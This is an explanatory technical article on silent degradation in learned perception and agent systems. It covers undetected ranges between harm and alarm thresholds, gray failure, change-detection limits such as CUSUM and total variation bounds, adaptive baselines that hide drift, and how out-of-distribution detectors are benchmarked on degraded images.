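# Silent degradation below fault thresholds in learned perception and agent systems

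## What silent degradation is and why alarms miss it

Silent degradation is a loss of input or output quality that harms a system's performance without triggering any alarm. It is a particular problem for learned systems, whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. In a chemical plant, a temperature sensor that feeds such a system can drift by a fraction of a degree a month. An LLM agent, a large language model that works toward a goal by calling software tools and reading their results, can receive half the records it requested in a response with a success code. In both cases the system may go on acting with normal confidence. Similarly, a perception model that misclassifies a truck as sky keeps running. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* points out that ordinary software more often fails visibly, with a server crash or an application error.

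Mud, for example, can build up on a car's forward camera over weeks of winter driving. *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* (2026), a study from Széchenyi István University in Hungary, reproduced this in a driving simulator. The researchers rendered six street scenes with a clean lens and again at ten rising levels of mud, producing roughly 73,000 muddy images. They then tested six families of object detectors, which draw boxes around things such as cars and pedestrians and give each box a confidence score. Detection got worse in every family as the mud spread, and the smallest models lost the most, although they had looked competitive on clean images. The decline was mostly gradual, apart from a sharper drop near 12% coverage, where the randomly generated mud happened to sit close to the center of the image. The study measured dirt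 by comparing each muddy frame with a clean version of the same frame. A car on the road has no such version to compare against, so its alarm has to rely on indirect signs of trouble.

### The undetected range

Severity is how strongly an input is degraded on a stated scale, here from 0 for a clean lens to 1 for the dirtiest one in the test. Two curves show how detection performance and the health score change with severity. Detection performance, such as the share of pedestrians the detector finds, starts high and falls. The health score is the number the alarm uses, such as image contrast or the detector's average confidence. It also falls, but not necessarily at the same severities.

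Performance drops far enough to be harmful at one level of severity, and the health score crosses the fault threshold at another. The fault threshold is the value at which the system declares a fault, warns the driver or shuts down. If harm comes before the alarm, the severities in between make up the undetected range. If the alarm comes first, there is no such range and the gap is warning time. A thrown clod of mud can take a car through the undetected range in an instant, whereas a slowly building film of dirt may keep it there for weeks. With the film of dirt, the detection delay, which is the time from the start of the change to the alarm, is long even though the alarm works as designed.

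Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, applied twelve kinds of artificial degradation to road images, in severity steps of 0.1, and counted the detector as failed once its accuracy had dropped 20% from its value on clean images. The detector's average confidence tracked accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.90, but neither it nor three standard image-quality scores gave any warning before the failure point. Aher also trained a network to grade camera degradation. Its alarm, which fires when the health score falls below 0.8, came on average 0.47 severity units before failure, and 0.50 units before failure for a blocked lens.

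So the undetected range is avoidable, at least for kinds of degradation included in the monitor's training. The training target for Aher's score multiplies a term (1 − *s*) for each kind of degradation, where *s* is the severity, and raises each term to a power that reflects how risky Aher judged that kind to be. For a blocked lens the power is 1.84. With no other degradation present, health is (1 − *s*)^1.84, which drops below 0.8 once *s* passes about 0.11. Much of the early warning therefore comes from powers that Aher chose in advance. A confidence alarm with a stricter cutoff would presumably also have fired earlier, with more unnecessary alarms.

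A single severity scale also leaves out where the dirt is. The drop at 12% coverage in the mud simulation suggests that position matters, and Guo and Song (2026) tested this directly in *Hidden Hazards*. They used 691 scenes from recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, each with a road user in the car's path. They added a patch of glare or lens dirt to each image, either over that road user or at the same height on the far side of the frame. They then tested three driving models that turn camera frames and a navigation command directly into a planned path. The patch left the plans unchanged when it was off to the side but altered them when it covered the road user. AutoVLA and Impromptu-VLA kept their speed or increased it, while Qwen-Drive slowed down. An alarm based on how much of the lens is dirty would score the two placements about equally, so it would apply the same fault threshold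 to both even though they affect performance differently.

### False alarms and missed detections

A false alarm is an alarm on a healthy reading, such as a dirty-lens warning when the lens is clean. A missed detection is a harmful degradation that triggers no alarm in time to act. Moving the threshold usually makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common. For any signal, there is a limit to how small or slow a change a monitor can catch at a tolerable false alarm rate.

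In *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) built a covered-lens alarm for surveillance cameras that accepts more missed cases in exchange for fewer false alarms. They deliberately limited it to obstructions that wipe out the texture of the image. It raised no false alarms in about nine hours of footage that contained no real event. On a public set of tampering videos, it caught two thirds of the covered-lens cases inside its declared scope and 1.6% of those outside. A thin film that blurs the view without flattening it could well fall into the second group. Nine hours is also a short trial, since an alarm that misfires once every three hours on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms in that time.

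Aher's monitor, by contrast, fired even for the five kinds of degradation, including sensor noise and glare, that never pushed the detector to the failure point. For image compression, its lead was 0.90 on a severity scale that ends at 1, so it fired at severity 0.1 or lower, where health by the formula is still 0.92 or above. These are false alarms if the monitor is meant to predict that the detector is about to fail, but not if it is meant to report a degraded image.

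### What the alarm can measure

Engineers often treat mud on a lens as distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. More specifically, it is a covariate shift, in which the images look different but the correct answers stay the same, because a pedestrian behind the smear is still a pedestrian. In a semantic shift, the model receives kinds of objects or content that were absent from its training data, such as a horse-drawn cart when the training images showed only motor traffic.

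An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input and uses a cutoff meant to flag those unlike the training data. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, argue that many such detectors respond more to new content than to poor image quality, so a sharp picture of an unfamiliar street may trigger the alarm while a smeared picture of a familiar one passes. Their own monitor measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of clean images. The operator sets its cutoff using only clean images, by choosing a tolerable false alarm rate. This is sensible when nobody has examples of failures to learn from, but it doesn't account for the severity of degradation at which object detection becomes dangerous, so nothing ensures that the alarm triggers before that point.

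Using confidence as an alarm takes less computation, since the detector already produces it. Its value depends on calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a camera system is well calibrated, 80% of the boxes it labels "pedestrian" at 80% confidence contain a pedestrian. A detector that is well calibrated on clean images can become poorly calibrated when the lens is dirty. Becker and colleagues also tested how well confidence separates clean from degraded images. They used AUROC, the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen degraded image is rated more suspect than a randomly chosen clean one; a result of 50 is no better than chance. The best confidence score reached an AUROC of about 53 at the mildest of five severity levels and 78 at the strongest, so it responds mainly to damage that is already heavy.

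Confidence and OOD scores can also trigger abstention, or selective prediction, in which a system declines to answer or act on an input. For example, a driver-assistance system may hand control back to the driver because the lens is too dirty. A system that relies on one of these scores to abstain will not do so when the score fails to detect the degradation.

### Why learned systems are prone to it

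A detector returns a well-formed list of boxes for any image, including a black one. The list for a black image is likely to be empty, which is also the correct output for an empty road, so no check on the output's format can distinguish the two cases.

Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) write in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* that "false negatives are silent." A second sensor such as radar can confirm or refute a box that the detector has drawn, but it has nothing to verify when a box is missing. In their experiment at the German Aerospace Center, a pedestrian detector with a fixed confidence cutoff of 0.7 had an average precision per frame of 0.996, so nearly every box it drew was right. Its average recall was 0.428, so it missed more than half of the pedestrians. Recall fell as image quality fell, while precision stayed high on the poorest images. An engineer who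 checked only the boxes would have found almost nothing wrong. The strict cutoff explains part of this result. High precision is not a general rule, since a second detector of a different design had a precision of only 0.366, but the problem of missing boxes doesn't depend on high precision.

Outside the laboratory, the true answers tend to arrive late or never. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, e-commerce and other industries. Teams can often see that their input data have drifted but lack timely labels to show whether the drift does any harm. Some systems also prevent the evidence from appearing when they act. If a recommender shows a reader one article, the team can't observe how that reader would have responded to another. Similarly, when the muddy camera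 misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes, the braking prevents the outcome that would have shown the miss.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review whose author heads a company in the field, formally defines silent failure for machines that move. A silent failure occurs when the system authorizes an action that is unacceptable given the true state of the world, or that the available evidence was too weak to justify. In Or's example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 meters per second needs 0.95 meters to stop, including a safety margin, but an obstruction has cut its reliable clearance to 0.8 meters. The planner works from an outdated map, the instruction is harmless, and the motor controller accepts the command, so the robot drives on. The definition is broad enough to count this as a silent failure even if the robot hits nothing, though no performance measure would register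 it.

### Gray failure

In 2017, Huang and colleagues described this problem in cloud computing as gray failure, a partial failure that a component's users experience while its health checks report it as working. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, traces the idea to what Huang and colleagues called differential observability, a gap between how a component appears to the application using it and how it appears to the system monitoring it. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a server with one faulty processor core that still answers every ping and returns the success code from its health page. The monitoring system lists the machine as healthy while the application running on it gets catastrophically slow responses.

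A typical health check for a camera confirms that frames arrive on time and in the right format, so a camera with mud on its lens still passes. This is worse than the case of the slow server, which causes a delay that the application can measure. The car's planning software receives a correctly formatted list of objects with one pedestrian missing. Nothing in the list indicates the omission, so the failure may go unnoticed until the car hits the pedestrian.

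*MeshHeal* (2026) applies the concept of gray failure to networks of LLM agents. An agent has a gray failure when it stays reachable and returns syntactically valid responses but has become less able to solve some tasks. Other agents therefore have to infer its condition from the quality of its work. Language models complicate this because they can restate an upstream error as plausible content.

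### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Automotive safety engineering divides these cases between two standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, in which a part fails to meet its specification, such as a dead row of pixels or a flipped bit in memory. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers functional insufficiencies, in which every part works as specified but the system cannot handle the situation. The muddy camera falls mostly under ISO 21448, because the image sensor correctly converts the light that reaches it, the cable delivers each frame, and the network computes the function it learned.

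This distinction largely explains why alarms miss silent degradation. Fault diagnostics compare a part with its specification, and here the part still meets it. But what counts as a fault depends on what the specification covers. If a manufacturer specifies that no more than a tenth of the lens may be blocked, and fits a sensor to check this, a diagnostic can catch mud beyond that limit. Conversely, a sensor that drifts within its permitted tolerance has no fault under its specification, even if a downstream model is sensitive to the drift.

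### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory can establish limits that apply to every monitor under stated assumptions, such as the minimum time needed to detect a shift of a given size. It does not establish how often real dirt or drift satisfies those assumptions.

Experiments can identify causes. Guo and Song changed only the position of the patch, so the change in the plan must come from hiding the road user. But the mud in such experiments is artificial, and each research group defines its own severity scale. A severity of 0.5 in one study has no fixed relation to 0.5 in another, and neither can be converted into weeks of winter driving.

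Field records, such as crash investigations and incident reports, document real harm but can't show how often it occurs, because they leave out the uneventful cases. A crash file describes a drive that ended in a collision, but not the drives with an equally dirty lens that ended safely. Field records also omit failures that nobody has noticed yet. Wu collected 22 incidents from one LLM agent system in continuous use and acknowledges that the collection necessarily excludes failures still silent at the time of writing, so the count is a lower bound.

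## Theory: how small or slow a change can be before no monitor catches it

An alarm that judges one reading at a time is fully described by the set of readings that trigger it, whether it is a cutoff on image contrast or a neural network trained to spot dirty lenses. Limits proved for all such sets therefore apply to every alarm of this kind, including ones nobody has built yet.

### One reading at a time

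Let *P* be the distribution of healthy readings, *Q* the distribution of degraded ones, and *A* the set of readings that trigger the alarm. The false alarm rate is then *P*(*A*) and the detection rate is *Q*(*A*). The total variation distance between the two distributions, TV(*P*, *Q*), is the largest value that |*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)| takes over all possible sets. So for any alarm rule:

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

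Computing a cleverer score from the reading doesn't get around this, because an alarm on the score is still an alarm on the reading.

Suppose that healthy readings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a fault moves the mean to 0.3. The distance between the two distributions is 2Φ(0.15) − 1, or about 0.12, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard Gaussian below *x*. An alarm that fires on every reading above 0.15, the midpoint between the two means, reaches this limit. It flags 56% of degraded readings but also 44% of healthy ones, which is too many false alarms for practical use. Limiting false alarms to 1% requires a cutoff of 2.33, which only about 2% of degraded readings exceed. No other rule with that false alarm rate catches more of them.

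A shift this small can still do harm. If a model averages an hour of temperature readings before acting, the averaging removes most of the noise but none of the shift. The full shift then affects the model's decisions, even though an alarm that checks single readings barely responds to it.

### Accumulating evidence

The alarm can also average readings. The noise in a mean of *n* independent readings shrinks with the square root of *n*, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in a single reading becomes 3 standard deviations in the mean of 100. At a 1% false alarm rate, this raises the detection rate from 2% to 75%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test for changes in how a language model tends to behave, and states that halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many test items. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*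 (2026) proves a similar limit for tests of whether some of a benchmark's questions leaked into a model's training data. For every possible test, the sum of the false alarm rate and the miss rate has a lower bound. If each leaked question leaves a trace of fixed strength, that bound stays near 1 as long as the leaked share is small compared with 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of questions. Detecting a leaked share half as large therefore takes about four times as many questions.

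Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, worked out what this means for a single conversation with a language model. The monitor in this calculation tracks the share of correct answers over the last 20 turns. If *σ*₀ and *σ*₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop, and *N* is the number of answers in the window, then an alarm with a 5% false alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if

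drop ≥ (1.645 *σ*₀ + 0.842 *σ*₁) / √*N*

For a model that normally gets 80% of answers right, the smallest drop a single check can detect is 24 percentage points, to 56%. A monitor that checks after each of 67 turns has 67 chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a stricter cutoff, which raises the smallest detectable drop to 38 points. Pooling answers from 18 conversations lowers it to 9 points. These figures are optimistic for a deployed system, where there is seldom a way to tell which answers were right.

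A fixed window also forces a choice in advance between a quick answer and a sensitive one. E. S. Page's cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), published in 1954, avoids that choice. Each reading *x* gets a score *Z*, the logarithm of how much likelier *x* is under the degraded distribution than under the healthy one. The procedure keeps a running total *W*, which starts at zero:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *Z*ₙ)

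The monitor raises an alarm once *W* reaches a threshold. In the Gaussian example *Z* = 0.3*x* − 0.045, so a healthy reading lowers *W* by 0.045 on average and a degraded one raises it by the same amount. Because *W* can't fall below zero, years of healthy readings don't create a deficit that degraded readings would have to offset before triggering an alarm.

Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, review the proofs that CUSUM is the best possible procedure in a specific sense. In 1971 Gary Lorden considered all procedures whose mean time between false alarms is at least *γ* readings. He measured each one's average detection delay in the worst case, over every possible moment of change and every possible history before it. As *γ* grows, the smallest achievable delay approaches

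delay ≈ ln(*γ*) / *D*

and CUSUM achieves it. Here *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average score *Z* of a degraded reading. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure for every *γ*, not just in the limit. Both results assume independent readings and known distributions before and after the change. Engineers rarely know the size of a shift beforehand, but Lorden also showed that a version of CUSUM that tries many sizes can match the formula in the limit.

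For a Gaussian shift, *D* is half the square of the shift, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. With one false alarm per 10,000 readings, ln(*γ*) is 9.21, and the formula gives a delay of about 205 readings for a shift of 0.3 and about 820 for a shift of 0.15.

These figures are somewhat high because the formula keeps only the largest term. A threshold of ln(*γ*) guarantees an average of at least *γ* readings between false alarms, but the actual interval is usually much longer. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives it as a constant times *e* to the power of the threshold, and for a shift of 0.3 that constant is roughly 30. If the threshold is lowered until false alarms actually come once per 10,000 readings, an approximation by David Siegmund that is accurate for small shifts gives delays of about 114 and 336 readings. At this false alarm rate, halving the shift triples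 the delay, and the ratio approaches four only as false alarms become extremely rare. With hourly readings and a false alarm about every 14 months, detection takes nearly five days for the larger shift and two weeks for the smaller.

Which method is optimal also depends on how delay is measured. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) points out that the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure has the shortest average delay when the change comes long after monitoring began, which is arguably closer to the case of an aging sensor. The assumption of independence matters more in practice. A camera that records 30 frames a second supplies fewer than 30 independent readings a second, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene.

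### How an adaptive baseline hides slow drift

CUSUM needs an estimate of what healthy readings look like. Many monitors base this estimate on recent data, so that the change from summer to winter doesn't trigger an alarm. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on drift detection in online retail, describes comparing the current window with either a moving reference, which is the window just before it, or a fixed reference, which is a sample collected before any drift.

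Suppose a monitor compares each reading with the mean of the previous 200, and the sensor drifts upward by 0.001 standard deviations per reading. Those 200 readings are on average 100.5 steps old, so their mean lags the current reading by 100.5 × 0.001, or about 0.1 standard deviations. In general, the gap is the drift rate times about half the window length, however long the drift has lasted. After 3,000 readings the sensor is off by 3 standard deviations, but the monitor still measures a gap of about 0.1.

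An alarm set at 3 standard deviations from a moving baseline would fire on about 0.14% of healthy readings and 0.19% of drifting ones, a difference few operators would notice. The same alarm with a fixed baseline would fire on half of all readings once the drift reached 3 standard deviations.

Comparing averages helps up to a point. The mean of the latest 200 readings differs from the mean of the 200 before them by 0.2, against noise of 0.1, so this drift would probably be detected. A drift five times slower would not stand out, though it would also reach 3 standard deviations, after 15,000 readings. Adding up all the gaps since monitoring began works better. Most readings cancel out of that sum, leaving a weighted comparison of the latest 200 readings with the first 200. This makes the baseline fixed again, which brings back the seasonal alarms that the moving baseline was meant to prevent.

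An overall average can hide drift in a similar way. *Detectability Limits for Intra-Block Temporal Drift in Finite-Key Entanglement-Based QKD* (2026), a paper on quantum cryptography, considers an error rate that is high early in a block of data and low later. A test on the block's average can't detect this, but the running total shows a clear rise before it returns to normal.

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, looked for the boundary experimentally with four simulated legged robots. A neural network predicted each robot's next sensor readings from its current ones, and alarms fired when the prediction error rose above its level in the first 300 steps. Hong then added a drift to the readings, an error that grew steadily with each step. Every type of alarm went from almost never detecting the drift to almost always detecting it within a narrow range of drift rates. Larger and more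 accurate prediction networks did not move the boundary. The alarms had a fixed baseline, but the network made its predictions from drifting readings, so part of the drift probably canceled out of the prediction error.

Hong also reports that no alarm detected a drift that rose and fell in a regular cycle, and attributes this to the ups and downs canceling out. But at the same setting, the steady drift's final size was 700 times the cyclic drift's peak, so the cyclic drift's small size may explain the missed detection as much as its shape does.

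A faster drift can also escape detection if it causes harm quickly. Hopper, a one-legged robot, fell on average 25 steps after one such drift began, while the alarms needed about 50 steps of drifting data. Hopper is a fragile case because it fell in about half of the episodes with almost no drift. But in any system, detection must take less time than the drift takes to cause harm.

Fixed baselines can also fail because the system may already be degrading while the monitor collects its reference data. Şenol tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B on 100-turn bookkeeping tasks, such as tracking stock across warehouses. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within roughly twenty turns, even when the questions got no harder, so the conversations meant to define normal behavior already included the decline. These models are well behind the current frontier, and newer ones may decline at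 a different rate.

### Why input shift and harm come apart

So far we have considered whether a monitor can detect a change in its signal. A change in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in error.

Suppose a model predicts pump failure whenever a sensor reads above 80 °C, the temperature at which the pump begins to fail. In summer every reading rises by 5 degrees, so the inputs have shifted, but the rule is still right every time. Now suppose instead that the temperatures don't change, but a maintenance crew installs a pump that fails at 70 °C. If a tenth of readings fall between 70 and 80 °C, the model's error rate rises from zero to 10% while the distribution of inputs stays the same.

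No function of the inputs alone can reveal a change that affects only the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this in two areas of application, where every label-free measure in its framework stayed exactly the same when only this relation changed. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2024) proves that the error rate can also stay constant during such a change, for example when a model starts making mistakes on one group of cases and stops making them on another group of the same size.

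*Failing Loudly* (2018) observes that data distributions shift constantly in practice, often without affecting predictions, although in theory the damage has no upper limit. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish shifts caused by population changes from those caused by data pipeline faults, because the same visible shift can come from either. They reproduce the suspected change on older data with known answers and measure its effect on the model.

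Signals taken from a model's outputs can also fail to track harm. In Şenol's conversations, a stability score measured the similarity between repeated answers to the same question. For GPT-4o-mini, the score rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy collapsed, because the model was converging on a wrong interpretation of the task. An alarm triggered by falling stability would never detect this failure, however much data it had.

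### What unlabeled data cannot settle

Inputs can shift without revealing whether the model has become better or worse. Consider a monitor that declares a machine faulty whenever its vibration is high. In the original data, half the machines are faulty. Vibration is high in 90% of the faulty machines and 30% of the sound ones, so the monitor is wrong 20% of the time, and 60% of all readings are high. Some months later, 84% of readings are high, and nobody has inspected the machines.

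One explanation is that 90% of the machines are now faulty, while faulty and sound machines each vibrate as they did before. In that case, the error rate has dropped to 12%. Another is that high readings have become more common for some other reason, while 75% of high readings still come from faulty machines and 87.5% of low readings still come from sound ones. In that case, the error rate has risen to 23%. Both explanations fit the unlabeled readings exactly.

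*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with Gaussian data and proves the general result. Even when the original labeled data and the new inputs are fully known, accuracy on the new data can be identified only if further assumptions determine how the new inputs relate to the correct answers. Any method that estimates accuracy without labels therefore relies on such an assumption, stated or not, and fails on some shifts that violate it.

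Several assumptions would be enough:

- **Covariate shift with overlap.** Each input keeps the same correct answer, and every new input could also have occurred in the original data. A muddy lens often breaks the second condition, because some smeared images look like nothing a clean lens produces.
- **Label shift.** The classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before. This is the first explanation in the vibration example.
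- **A limited joint shift.** Labels and only a few input features change together, the case that *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) treats.
- **Calibration on the new data.** The model's average confidence then equals its accuracy. Garg and colleagues warn that deep networks calibrated on their original data seldom stay calibrated elsewhere.

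Unlabeled data can sometimes rule out one of these assumptions, but it can't confirm any of them. True labels can replace the assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of true labels with many machine-generated ones, which lets it control false alarms without assuming the deployed model is calibrated.

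### When out-of-distribution detection is learnable

An OOD detector is further limited because it normally learns from healthy data only. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when such training can succeed. They call the problem learnable if some algorithm, given enough healthy data, comes arbitrarily close to the best detector available to it. The same algorithm must do this for every pairing of healthy and OOD data under consideration, at a rate that doesn't depend on the pairing.

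The central requirement is the linear condition. Let *α* be the share of the detector's inputs in use that are OOD. For every *α*, the lowest achievable error on the mixed data must equal (1 − *α*) times the lowest error on healthy data plus *α* times the lowest error on OOD data. In effect, a single detector has to be as good as possible on both kinds of input.

The condition fails when healthy and OOD inputs overlap and a suitable detector could classify either kind perfectly if only that kind were present. An input in the overlap could be of either kind, and the best guess depends on *α*, the proportion of inputs that are OOD. The training data contain no OOD inputs, so the algorithm can't learn *α* and must use the same detector for every value of it. Therefore, no algorithm can learn to detect every possible kind of OOD data.

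Detection can be unlearnable even when healthy and OOD data don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors built from fully connected neural networks, detection across all non-overlapping cases is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Detection is more feasible when the healthy data come from a limited set of known distributions, or when OOD images differ clearly from healthy ones in both content and style. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the results to AUROC, the ranking measure common in benchmark tests, and conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

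The negative results use a strict standard of success. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes it to non-uniform learnability, in which, roughly, the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under this weaker standard.

Fang and colleagues define OOD data as inputs from new classes, so their theorems don't apply directly to a dirty lens. Their argument about overlap still does, and mild degradation is the hardest case, since a lightly smeared image could also come from a clean lens on a hazy day. A model can also create overlap where the inputs have none. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The classifier had never had to tell dogs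 from cats, so its internal features for the two largely coincided, and a detector that used those features did barely better than chance.

### Is "evaluation blindness" more than a definition?

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes a general test for silent failure, a detectability predicate that takes the state of a failing system and the set of measurements in use. The predicate equals 1 if at least one measurement falls outside its normal distribution, and 0 otherwise. Bajaj calls the blindness incidental if some measurement not yet deployed could reveal the failure using signals already available, and structural if no function of those signals could. The replaced pump is a structural case for a monitor that receives only temperatures, but an incidental one if the plant's computer also holds the maintenance log.

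This distinction is useful because it separates failures that need a better alarm from those that need a new source of information. Otherwise, the predicate is mostly a definition. It includes no false alarm rate, and a Gaussian reading is never strictly "outside" its normal distribution, so the answer depends on where someone sets the cutoff. The total variation bound and the delay formula then give the limits.

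Whether a fault is structural or incidental can also depend on which signals count as available. Bajaj describes a bug in a widely used library for training language models that corrupted the training updates while the usual metrics looked normal. A contributor found it by comparing the code with another project's specification. Bajaj classifies the bug as structural because no measurement taken during training could have exposed it without that comparison. If the specification counts as an available signal, the bug is incidental.

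### What a second signal changes

These limits apply only to the signal that the alarm receives. A degradation that is too small or slow to detect in that signal may still be detectable with a second, independent one.

A second signal helps more when the degradation shifts it more relative to its noise. Adding a second thermometer with the same shift of 0.3 standard deviations and independent noise raises the single-reading detection rate only from about 2% to 3%, at a 1% false alarm rate. The gain is larger over time because the two divergences add, which halves the delay given by the delay formula. A precise reference thermometer, on which the same drift amounts to 3 standard deviations, would detect it from one reading 75% of the time.

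For the vibration monitor, a few inspections could show which explanation is right, even though no number of unlabeled readings can. If technicians open up 30 machines with high vibration, they should find about one with no fault if the first explanation is right, and seven or eight if the second is.

The second signal's failures, as well as its noise, must be independent of the first's. Two cameras behind the same dirty windshield can miss the same pedestrian, and comparing their outputs would not reveal the error because the outputs agree.

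## Benchmark tests of out-of-distribution detectors on mildly degraded inputs

Most published OOD detectors score each input on its own, without a second sensor, and usually rely on the model already in use. Researchers have compared dozens of them on public image datasets, but mostly with sharp images of unfamiliar things rather than degraded images of familiar ones.

### How a detector scores an image

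An image classifier gives each class it knows a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. The standard baseline detector uses the highest probability as its score and treats an input as suspect when that score is low. Suppose the logits are 6 for "car", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "cyclist", so the probability of a car is 99%. If dirt on the lens lowers all three logits by 3, the probability stays at 99%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) compares several scores, including the energy score, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials. In this example, the energy score drops from 6.0 to 3.0, reflecting a loss of evidence that the highest probability does not.

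Other detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers from which it computes the logits. The Mahalanobis detector finds the average features of each class in the training data and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest average. It divides the distance in each direction by the standard deviation of healthy images in that direction, so a move of 2 units adds 0.25 to the squared distance where the standard deviation is 4 and 16 where it is 0.5. Nearest-neighbor detectors instead measure the distance to the most similar training images.

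A third family needs a separate generative model of healthy images. Density methods treat an image as suspect if the model assigns it a low likelihood. Reconstruction methods have the model rebuild the image, for example by adding noise and removing it, and treat the image as suspect if the result differs greatly from the original. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, warn that raw likelihood can rank images wrongly because it is sensitive to low-level image statistics.

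All these detectors then need a cutoff, which benchmarks usually set so that 95% of clean images pass. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that also pass. (The "false positive" in its name is a missed detection, because these benchmarks treat a clean image as the positive case.) For the energy score on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Guglielmo and Masana report an FPR95 of about 50% with a common network, ResNet-50. The cutoff also flags 5% of clean images. For a camera recording 30 frames a second, that would mean an average of 1.5 false alarms a second, which is too many for warning a driver frame by frame.

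### What the benchmarks reward

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, divides its test images into "near" and "far" sets according to how much their content differs from the known classes. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which consists of small images in ten classes, the near sets contain other everyday objects and the far sets include handwritten digits and house numbers. These are all semantic shifts, meaning changes in what the image shows, so a detector can do well on them without responding to blur or dirt.

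"Full-spectrum" benchmarks go further and count corrupted images of known classes as in-distribution. In a test with equal numbers of clean images, corrupted images and images of new classes, a detector that separates new classes perfectly and is unaffected by corruption gets an AUROC of 100. A second detector separates new classes from clean images just as well but gives corrupted images the same high scores as new classes, so unlike the first, it could warn of a dirty lens. Its AUROC is only 75, because it does no better than chance at telling corrupted images from new classes.

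*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counts as OOD three variants of ImageNet that full-spectrum tests count as in-distribution: ImageNet-C, which contains artificial corruptions; ImageNet-R, which contains changes of style; and ImageNet-V2, a new sample of images from the same classes. Flagging a blurred photograph of a dog therefore raises a detector's score in this test but lowers it in a full-spectrum test.

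### Should a detector flag a degraded image?

The two labeling schemes reflect a disagreement about what a model should do with a degraded input. Li and colleagues argue that in many applications it should keep working. For example, a hospital wants a model that can read scans from another hospital's machine, not just flag them as different. Engineers already design networks and training data so that such changes have little effect on the output, so using the output to detect those changes conflicts with that goal.

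Li and colleagues also trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure, which adds images from outside the network's classes and trains it to give every class equal probability on them. The network trained with outlier exposure was better at detecting most sets of new classes, but its accuracy on images with covariate shift was more than 10% lower.

Mondal and colleagues want detectors to flag covariate shift because it can make a network's answers unreliable. This argument is strongest when the degradation has destroyed information the task needs. If a smear completely hides a pedestrian, even a network that generalizes well can't tell from the image whether the pedestrian is there. The system should then reject the image or use another source of information.

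These positions mostly concern different severities of corruption. A model should handle a faint haze and reject an opaque smear, and the boundary between them depends on where the model starts to fail. Neither labeling scheme locates this boundary, because both give all corrupted images the same label whether or not the model still classifies them correctly.

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to build a score that responds only to shifts that matter to the model. For a model output *f* and a density *p* of healthy data, it is

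score(*x*) = Δ*f*(*x*) + ∇log *p*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*)

The gradient ∇*f* describes how the output changes with each input value, and ∇log *p* points toward more typical data. The curvature term Δ*f* makes the score average zero on healthy data. In the simplest test, two inputs follow independent standard Gaussians and the task is to predict *x*₂ − *x*₁. For a model that has learned this exactly, the score is *x*₁ − *x*₂. If both inputs rise by 7, the average score correctly stays at zero, because the difference between them hasn't changed. If one rises by 7 and the other falls by 7, the average score moves 14 away from zero. The small network trained in this test also had its largest error in that direction. A score based only on density was nearly the same for every direction of shift.

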